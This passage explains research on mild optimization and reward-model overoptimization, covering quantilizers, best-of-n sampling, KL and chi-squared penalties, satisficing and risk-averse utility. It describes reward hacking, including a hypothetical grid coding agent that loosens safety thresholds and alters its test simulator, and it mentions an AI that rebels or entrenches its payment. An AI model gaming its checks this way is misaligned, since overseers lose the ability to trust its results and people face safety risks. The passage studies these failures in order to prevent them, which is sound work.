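|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Quantilize whole plans, q = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 10 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 billion |

Good and bad luck largely cancel out over a long plan, so even the best tenth of people's long plans are only slightly better than average. An agent that must do a long task well therefore needs a very small q, or a different argument for its safety.

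One such argument is that the harms of separate steps add up. The total expected harm is then at most 10 times the base's, even if the agent quantilizes each step. A similar approach works for an agent that moves between a finite number of states, if the harm depends only on which states it visits. The designer can limit how many times more often the agent visits each state than people do, and a computer can efficiently find the best policy within that limit. The share-trading example shows how this assumption can fail, since no single trade does any harm.

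### What a small q costs

The ceiling limits good actions as much as bad ones. If people would find an excellent design once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000. To produce it half the time, the agent needs q = 0.000002, and an equally rare harmful action could then also have a 50% chance of being chosen. Cohen and colleagues accept the same trade-off for their own proposal, which aims for an agent that performs somewhat better than people and avoids catastrophe. They expect any such limit to hold back a system capable of much more.

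In some tasks, a designer who distrusts the very highest scores may do better by excluding the actions that receive them. In the earlier example, an agent that discards the top 0.1% of the base distribution and samples from the next 0.9% never takes the harmful action, and its average score falls only from 0.995 to 0.9945. This resembles refusing bets with implausibly large estimated edges. It works if the worst errors are at the very top, but it also discards any truly exceptional actions there.

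The fraction has to refer to the base distribution, because the faulty model controls the scores. Another suggestion, sampling from all actions that score within, for example, 10% of the highest, can force the agent to take a harmful action. If a harmful action scores 20 and every other action scores 1 or below, only the harmful one is left to sample.

Rare, enormous harms are also a problem for the guarantee. If people cause one catastrophe per million decisions, and each does a billion units of harm, the expected harm per decision is 1,000 for the base distribution and may be 100,000 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If nobody can bound the harm, the guarantee gives no useful limit on its expected value. But a catastrophe is still at most 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. A designer who thinks the base probability is at most one in a billion, and will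 tolerate one in a million, can therefore set q at 0.001 without estimating the harm.

### When quantilization suits a task

Carey studied proxies that leave out benefits as well as harms. The theorems again assume that the base distribution's average hidden loss, minus any hidden benefits, is at most k. The rule with the best guarantee depends on what else the designer can rule out.

| What the score may leave out | Rule with the best guarantee |
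|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilization |
| Harms of any size, benefits up to a known limit | Quantilization with a larger q, or imitation |
| Benefits of any size, harms up to a known limit | Full optimization or imitation |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitation |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If people's actions include large hidden benefits and equally large hidden harms, the two cancel out when the agent imitates people, but a quantilizer might drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. In Carey's formula, hidden benefits of up to b lower the quantilizer's guarantee by b(1 − q)/q. In the example with k = 0.005 and q = 0.1, hidden benefits of up to 0.1 cut the guarantee from 0.90 to zero. Raising q to 0.46 brings it back up to 0.64. Once hidden benefits may reach about 0.5, the designer can't do better than imitation.

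If the hidden harm of any action is at most h, full optimization guarantees the highest score minus h. With a highest score of 1 and h = 0.3, that is 0.70, more than the 0.495 that imitation guarantees. With h = 0.8, full optimization guarantees only 0.20, so imitation is better. No quantilizer between full optimization and imitation can guarantee more than the better of the two. A separate limit on how much damage any action can do may therefore remove the need for quantilization.

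If hidden benefits and harms can both have any size, the guarantee holds only if the agent imitates people exactly. Any departure means taking some action less often than people do and another more often, and the first may have a huge benefit that offsets a huge harm from the second at the rates people take them. Carey thinks this is the right assumption for a general-purpose autonomous agent, whose actions could have far-reaching consequences. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

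Quantilization is therefore more promising for limited tasks. In the essay, Carey says it is suitable only if doing the task somewhat better than a person would is enough. Together, the score and people's demonstrations must cover everything important, and the agent must not make large unnoticed benefits rarer. The score must also rise steeply enough among people's better actions to justify departing from imitation. Drafting routine letters might meet these conditions, but running a company probably would not.

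### Experiments with learning from demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading proxy scores. To quantilize, Carey ranked demonstrations from human players by the proxy, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared these agents with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

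| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True goal | What the proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | 901 | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| One-legged hopping robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned over and fell |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

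In all three tasks, the maximizer got a high proxy score and a low true one, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. The maximizer was easy to beat because Carey chose proxies that a maximizer could exploit. Imitation is a better comparison, and the quantilizers' results against it were much weaker. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation at hopping, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

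The hopping result shows the kind of proxy that suits a quantilizer. Among human players, runs with more forward lean tended to be better, so the top of the ranking contained good runs. The proxy became misleading only when an agent increased it far beyond human levels.

In theory, quantilizers should have done best in pinball, the only task where the score could leave out harms but not benefits. They didn't in the experiments, perhaps because the trained agents were only approximate quantilizers. A network that imitates the best games can still make moves that no player made, so nothing enforced the density ceiling. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since the top tenth of the pinball games is only 38. The experiments therefore test the usefulness of learning from selected demonstrations more than they test Taylor's guarantee.

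### Best-of-n sampling

How to train a true quantilizer remains unclear. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a participant who had made a related proposal called it an open problem. The reference page *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a developer who can sample from the base distribution can approximate a quantilizer without training one. For q = 0.01, she could draw 1,000 candidate actions, score them, and pick one at random from the ten best.

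Best-of-n sampling is simpler still, and language-model developers use it widely. The system draws n candidates independently from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. The probability that an action a is among the n draws is at most nγ(a), so the density ratio is at most n. In the earlier example, best-of-100 returns the harmful action 0.01% of the time, like the quantilizer with q = 0.01. The ordinary actions it returns have an average score of 0.990, slightly below the quantilizer's 0.995.

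The number n has to balance two risks, which Huang and colleagues describe with a bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores under the base distribution, R the largest possible true reward, and C the largest density ratio of a good policy that the developer would like to match. For n of at least C, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

R exp(−n/C) + ε√n.

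The first term is the risk of drawing no good candidate, and the second is the risk of selecting a candidate because of a scoring error. With R = 1, C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.41 for n = 20, 0.11 for n = 100 and 0.32 for n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the actual loss grows with √n in some cases. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which judges responses by how often they beat a rival, derives a bound with a term roughly proportional to n times the scoring error. Like q, n is a fixed ceiling that someone has to tune, but the best n varies by request and developers may have no way of finding it.

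Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the square of the density ratio. Each action's density ratio is then proportional to how far its score exceeds some threshold, instead of growing exponentially with the score. In the earlier example, with a penalty coefficient of 1, the chance of the harmful action falls from 99.6% under the KL penalty to 0.002%, and the average score of ordinary actions stays at 0.58. If the faulty model gave the harmful action a score of 20,000, its chance would rise to 2%. This penalty is much safer than the KL penalty against a large error, but it caps the density ratio only if the scores are capped, as Huang and colleagues assume.

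The ceiling of n also holds for only one round of selection. A developer might train a model to imitate its own best-of-10 answers, then use the trained model as the new base and repeat. After three rounds, even with perfect imitation, an action could be 1,000 times as likely as under the original base distribution.

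## Tuned restraint in trained models and what happens when the score is wrong

Best-of-n selection changes which answer a user sees but does not change the language model. Developers also change the model itself, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose which of two answers they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and because the reward model learns from limited data, it gives high scores to some bad answers.

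Developers restrain this process in three main ways. They subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, stop training early, or, when they select from sampled answers instead of training, limit the number of samples. Each method has one main number to tune, and none of them corrects the reward model's errors.

### Why true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a proxy for human judgement. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy model and scored the results with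 the gold one. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose only to a peak and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula has the same shape as the approximate growth rate of a Kelly bettor. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gold score peaks at 2 nats, the best n is 19, and the whole gain is gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at 2.7 times the best distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up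 to n = 60,000.

Random noise in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a fraction s²/(s² + τ²) of any rise in the score is real, as with the estimated edges of bets. True quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers in the data were usually better, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the optimized model then writes answers that are far too long. Shrinking the scores to allow for noise wouldn't help best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

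Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than early stopping. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the original, and a stronger penalty made the model stop sooner. The penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but with no measurable gain in gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a KL limit tuned for one method is likely to be wrong for another.

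Some methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

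### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much more. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

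σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Once K passes roughly ln(pM), a larger budget does not raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in proportion to √(ln M), as predicted, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while a straight line in M reached only 0.571. On either of the first two fits, the benefit of more data diminishes quickly.

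A developer can't calculate the right budget from this formula because she doesn't know p. If her guess at p is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the budget is off by 6.9 nats. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold score at many settings. Their theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls after the peak. The proofs that the ceiling is nearly reachable use a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data. Extra optimization against such a proxy doesn't help or hurt, but real reward models have worse errors.

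### When rare scoring errors are enormous

How badly a KL limit can fail depends on how fast large scoring errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the scores of the original model's answers have a heavy tail, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that target within the limit.

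One can build such a policy by picking a large value t and raising the total probability of answers with errors above t to c/t. These answers add at least c to the average score. Raising their probability from p to a = c/t adds about a ln(a/p) to the KL divergence. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Size of error, t | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
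|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the logarithm grows slowly as *t* rises while *a* shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, so the KL divergence goes to zero. With the light tail, the logarithm grows as fast as *t*, which offsets the decrease in *a*. Gaining 10 points under this light tail requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats, so a small KL limit keeps the gain small.

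In the last row, the agent behaves as it did before in 99.999% of cases, so its true quality barely changes. If true quality has a light tail, any improvement in it must vanish as the KL divergence approaches zero. The agent's enormous score then comes entirely from errors.

The same paper gives conditions under which a KL penalty works. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence matters as much as the light tail. In one example, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of ordinary quality have any errors. Selecting for extreme scores then mostly finds ordinary answers with large errors, and true quality stays bounded.

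Current reward models probably avoid the extreme failure. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 answers from a chat model, though the results on random text were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse errors. Light tails also don't prevent the ordinary rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. The paper suggests that errors and quality are not independent in that case, because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also be ones that people dislike.

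The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. According to the paper, training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase KL divergence along with the score. The paper describes a greater risk when developers adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence at a target. The agent can then raise its score by making its exploits more severe, while the quality of its other answers declines.

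Bounding the scores removes the heavy tail. But a trading agent's true rewards can be heavy-tailed too, and an agent that learns from clipped profits is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Chi-squared divergence in place of KL

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the base distribution, so it rises much faster than KL divergence when a rare action becomes common. In the second row of the table, the heavy-tailed policy has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

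A short calculation shows what this restraint guarantees. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the base distribution, and let r be their correlation there, which must be positive. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy with chi-squared divergence D can move the average of any such error by at most √D. Therefore

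true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)]/r.

With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at D = 1 must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. At D = 4, the true reward could fall by a quarter of a standard deviation despite the same proxy gain.

A designer can estimate r without observing the optimized agent by having people judge a sample of the base model's answers. But the sample can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that one answer in a million scores 1,000 standard deviations too high. A sample of 10,000 answers misses this error 99% of the time, and r then appears to be 1 when it is actually 0.71. An agent that gives the faulty answer 0.1% of the time has D of about 1 and a proxy gain of 1. The designer would conclude that the true gain was also 1, when it is about zero.

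The guarantee also holds only if the errors have finite variance. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t^1.5, the policy in the table has a chi-squared divergence of about 100/√t, which goes to zero as t grows. Chi-squared divergence then fails for the same reason as KL divergence. A ceiling on each action's density ratio doesn't have this weakness.

When an agent takes many steps, small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. A driver who turns the wheel slightly more than usual may end up off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies visit each situation instead of comparing their actions step by step. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that its result also applies to KL divergence between these visit frequencies.

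Huang and colleagues proposed selecting answers with a penalty on the squared density ratio, which is also a chi-squared penalty. For several base models on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. With the chi-squared method, accuracy levelled off instead. A developer can then draw many samples without worrying about n, but must choose the penalty coefficient, which determines where accuracy levels off.

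They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about ¼ε√C, where ε is the root-mean-square scoring error and C is the average density ratio of a good policy that the developer wants to match. With ε = 0.01 and C = 20, this limit is about 0.011. Lowering it requires a better reward model or a base model that produces good answers more often.

### Tuning the number of samples

The best n depends heavily on how common the scoring errors are. Suppose true quality rises steadily with the score, from 0 at the bottom to 0.99 at the 99th percentile, but the top 1% of answers exploit the reward model and are worth nothing. Average quality under best-of-n is then

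n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n + 1).

It is 0.49 for a single random answer, 0.81 for n = 10 and 0.36 for n = 100. If only 0.01% of answers were exploits, n = 100 would be about the best choice and give 0.98. The best n is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the share of exploits, but the developer usually doesn't know that share.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term "hacking threshold" for the setting at which true reward peaks. They write that as optimization pressure increases, true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once, which would make the best setting easy to search for.

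The theorem as stated omits a condition it needs on how true quality varies with the score. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score are good, those between the 90th and 99.9th are exploits, and the top 0.1% are good again. Under best-of-n, the chance of getting a good answer falls from 61% at n = 3 to 5% at n = 50, then rises to 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction only once as the score rises.

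Khalaf and colleagues also study softer forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring higher scores by an adjustable amount. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the best, so the developer tunes only the average number. When scores are evenly spread, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for the same average score. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best setting for each method, but it requires true rewards for a sample of answers.

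*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example in which the right n for best-of-n sampling depends on where the proxy's error lies. A model has five possible outputs, with an average true reward of 0.31. If the proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, the average true reward reaches 0.68 at n = 8 and falls below 0.31 by n = 100. If it overrates the most common output, which is worthless, every n above 1 makes the result worse, because the agent can exploit the error without moving far from its ordinary behaviour.

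### What each restraint controls

Wahi compares restraints on training, selection and written instructions by what each one limits. The table does the same for the restraints in this section.

| Restraint | What the developer sets | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Price per nat | Nothing directly, unless scores are bounded |
| KL budget | Average log density ratio | Average departure, but not the density ratio of any one answer |
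| Best-of-n | Number of samples | Density ratio, at most n for every answer |
| Early stopping | Training steps | Training time, and departure only indirectly |
| Limit on edits to instructions | Amount of text changed | Text, but not the behaviour that results |

A KL budget gives one general guarantee. If the scoring errors all lie within a range of width W, moving K nats from the original model changes the average error by at most W√(K/2). When the proxy and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, W is at most 2. The change is therefore at most 0.2 at 0.02 nats and at most 1 at 0.5 nats. From 2 nats onward, the bound doesn't limit the change, because it is at least as large as the full range of possible errors.

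A smaller KL divergence doesn't always mean less exploitation. In one of Wahi's examples with three outputs, a policy at 0.013 nats moves towards the overrated output and has a larger error than a policy at 0.28 nats that moves away from it.

The last row of the table matters for systems that improve themselves by rewriting their instructions. A short edit can change behaviour a great deal. Wahi reports that in one working system, a single revision raised the share of explanations accepted by an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

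Developers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the score. A stopping rule that waits for the proxy to level off may act too late, because true quality can fall while the proxy is still rising. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a Minecraft agent to find situations that a video-prediction model got wrong, with a KL penalty for departing from a pretrained player. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the agent learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large prediction errors of little use for training. Coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5 suppressed this behaviour. The researchers recognized the problem partly because they tracked camera movement separately from the score.

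### How much information a safe objective needs

The failures so far are mostly mild, such as overlong answers or wasted training. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimizing a proxy leads to disaster. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

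They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes does little, good or bad, so the designer keeps roughly what she already had. The contemporary value is the best average reward such an agent's policy can achieve. An agent that knows the world perfectly but pursues an unrelated goal may rearrange it in ways that destroy what she values. The primordial value is the average reward this agent produces, which they assume is close to zero. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two values.

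In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because people wouldn't accept its changes to the code.

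Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold v. With u equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, the minimum is

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))],

where p is the largest chance, over all outcomes, that a fully informed agent could bring that particular outcome about. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so she has to describe many alternatives.

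For example, if v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments could supply at most 300,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the actual requirement for the coding agent to be far larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

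The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict the reward of a nearly identical one. This is a very strong assumption, because reward models are useful only to the extent that they generalize. The theorem also assumes that the rewards are independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Rewards are the same within each group and independent between groups, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance is about as small as for a single outcome, but their argument requires that if one outcome in a group is possible, all of them are. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" seems easier to reach than any exact sequence of events within it.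 If p were one half, the minimum in the example would be under 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues also say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but that depends on how well those objectives generalize, which the theorems do not establish.

Aouad and colleagues use a similar model but find no catastrophe, mainly because they assume a different starting point. In their model, the original policy is only as good as an average answer, so optimizing for a useless proxy loses nothing. In Marklund and colleagues' model, doing nothing is much better than a typical outcome of determined optimization, so a capable agent with a poor proxy can make things much worse. Marklund and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for an agent that runs an energy grid, and Aouad and colleagues' for a model that answers questions.

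### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also show that a restrained agent can do better than an agent that knows nothing. They start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and let the agent depart from it, with a penalty based on KL divergence. The parameter λ sets the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows the agent approaches full optimization of it.

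Their theorem, Goldilocks' Law, applies when some of those starting policies are really better than others. In that case, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some λ above zero give a higher average true reward than the contemporary value. When λ is very small, the true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between the policies' proxy scores and their true values. If the proxy is even slightly informative, this covariance is positive, so a small increase in λ from zero raises the true reward.

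The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but not where it is or how much the designer would gain from it. The proxy in the theorem can be chosen along with λ, so the result may not hold for the proxy she already has. If that proxy overrates a common harmful action, as in Wahi's second case, the covariance can be negative, in which case even slight pressure makes things worse.

To find a good λ, the designer needs some measure of true reward. Gao and colleagues had a gold model, and HedgeTune needs a sample of true rewards. With written answers, a developer can try several settings, ask people to judge the results and go back to the best one. She can't safely do this with the energy grid, because the first sign that λ is too high might be the blackout.

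Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, instead of fixing the proxy at the start. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of a similar approach, in which developers regularly train a new reward model on fresh comparisons. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. Retraining reduces the loss from moving beyond the original training data, but not the error from ordinary noise.

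## Satisficing and other proposals for mild optimization

The restraints on trained models weaken the pursuit of a score that can always go higher. Mild optimization aims instead for an agent that stops once it has done enough. *Mild optimization*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, gives an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent asked to paint one car pink should do so and stop, rather than fill galaxies with pink cars or keep working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

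Mild optimization is different from low impact. A low-impact agent tries to change as little as possible apart from the car's colour, and it may try as hard as it can to minimize that change. If its measure of impact has a flaw, the agent will then tend to exploit it. A mild agent stops once the impact is fairly low. But a plan that takes little effort can still have enormous effects, so Arbital recommends combining mild optimization with low impact.

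The proposals are easier to compare on one version of this task, in which the agent can try to paint any number of cars. Each attempt costs $100 and independently has a 90% chance of success.

### A goal with a maximum

The designer can cap how much any outcome is worth to the agent. For example, if the agent's utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a million pink cars are worth no more than one. This protects against exaggerated promises. An agent that counted pink cars would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of ten million pink cars to one for certain, but the bounded agent values that chance at a millionth of the certain pink car.

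The cap doesn't limit effort. An agent that maximizes this utility maximizes its probability of success, and it will spend without limit if three things are true:

1. It is never completely certain of success, because its camera may be faulty or someone may repaint the car.
2. Some further action, such as painting another car or hiring a guard, always raises the probability slightly.
3. Its utility does not count the cost of that action.

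| Cars attempted | Chance that at least one is pink | Score if each attempt costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.890 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.970 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.969 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.950 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.000 |

Arbital argues that if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, the agent will use all the energy in the universe. The second condition may fail in practice. In this example, ordinary computer arithmetic would round the probability to 1 after 17 cars, and the agent would have no reason to continue. But most real doubts don't shrink tenfold with every $100.

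A current version of bounded utility applies to money and other resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that they would choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100. A system with bad goals might then accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of gambling on a rebellion. One such utility function is 1 − e^(−ax) for x dollars, which never exceeds 1. With a = 0.01, the agent prefers a sure $70 to an even chance of any sum, however large. Overestimating the prize therefore can't make the agent take that gamble, but overestimating the odds can. If its model puts the chance at 90%, the agent will turn down a sure $230 for a large enough prize. A powerful agent might also try to make its payment more certain by removing people's ability to take it back.

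In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have this kind of preference. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained the models to behave like it, without showing them the format of the test questions. The models were competitive with models trained directly on the test, and two of the four generalized better to unfamiliar questions. But answers to questions about gambles are only weak evidence of how a system would act if it could really seize resources.

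Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, combine a maximum reward with a very low minimum. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is also possible. Once it has learned to expect rewards near 1, it can gain little from a new scheme but could lose a lot. Suppose L is 100 and a scheme would raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.999%. The agent will refuse if it sees more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up at −100. If its predicted reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also hands over control at random times to learn from the mentor, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

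They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that if a short program can recognize a kind of event, the agent's own optimizing never causes such an event before a mentor has. A larger L makes the agent more cautious, but their bound on its losses while learning grows roughly with L². The proofs concern an ideal agent whose beliefs cover every computable environment, including the true one, and no computer can calculate such beliefs exactly. The protection also depends on the agent being unsure what follows a new action. An overconfident model that assigns no chance of disaster to a new scheme would remove this protection.

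### A charge for time or resources

Penalizing the agent for what it uses gives it a reason to stop. If each attempt lowers utility by 0.01, the agent does best with two cars. The penalty can also apply to time. *Mild Optimization*, an index of essays on the forum LessWrong, lists a time-penalty proposal that Linda Linsefors published in 2019.

Flat penalties did badly in the factory example because a broken model could predict a gain larger than any penalty. Here the goal is never worth more than 1, so the agent will never choose a plan it expects to use more than 100 attempts, or $10,000. Combining a penalty with a bounded utility therefore caps predicted spending.

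Below that ceiling, spending depends on the model, and underestimating the chance of success is the dangerous error, the opposite of the bettor's. If the agent believes that each attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, it paints 22 cars instead of two. If it believes 99%, it does too little, painting one car and leaving an actual 10% chance of failure. Underestimating costs is also dangerous, because an agent that expects a paint factory to cost almost nothing may build one for a tiny gain in certainty.

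A penalty on resource use covers only the resources the designer measures. For example, a penalty on the agent's own working time does not count the time used by other programs it starts. Limiting resource use also does not necessarily limit harm.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

An agent can also stop by accepting any option above a threshold, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that the agent aims for a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single best one, and that its behaviour changes once it reaches that range. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version in which the agent takes the first action whose value exceeds the threshold.

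If the car-painting agent's threshold is a 95% probability of success, it can attempt two cars and stop, because a 99.999% probability counts no more than 95%. But attempting a million cars also meets the threshold. Arbital concludes that satisficing permits mild behaviour without ruling out extreme behaviour.

The agent's behavior therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans. Suppose it draws plans at random from those people would propose and takes the first acceptable one. If half of people's plans are acceptable, no plan becomes more than twice as likely as it is among people, and the agent is a quantilizer with q = 0.5. This protection comes mainly from drawing on plans people would propose. If the agent instead considers the plans with the shortest descriptions first, it may start with a drastic one.

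A high threshold weakens the protection against scoring errors. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans in random order and takes the first one that meets its threshold. A faulty model gives one disastrous plan a 100% chance of success, and the estimates for the other 999 are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With a threshold of 95%, about 50 good plans pass, so the agent picks the disastrous plan about 2% of the time. With a threshold of 99.9%, only about one good plan passes, and the risk is about 50%. A threshold can also be too high for any plan to reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studied a satisficing rule for repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs and found that exploration does not settle if the threshold is too high.

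The designer also has to decide what the threshold applies to. If the agent needs only an expected total of one pink car, a one-in-a-million chance of a million cars is enough. A threshold on the probability of success rules this gamble out.

Some language-model developers use thresholds for only part of the objective. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which maximizes the helpfulness of answers while keeping a harmlessness score above a minimum. In a preliminary test with scores from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score further seemed unnecessary. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties was 22.3 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method for balancing several goals.

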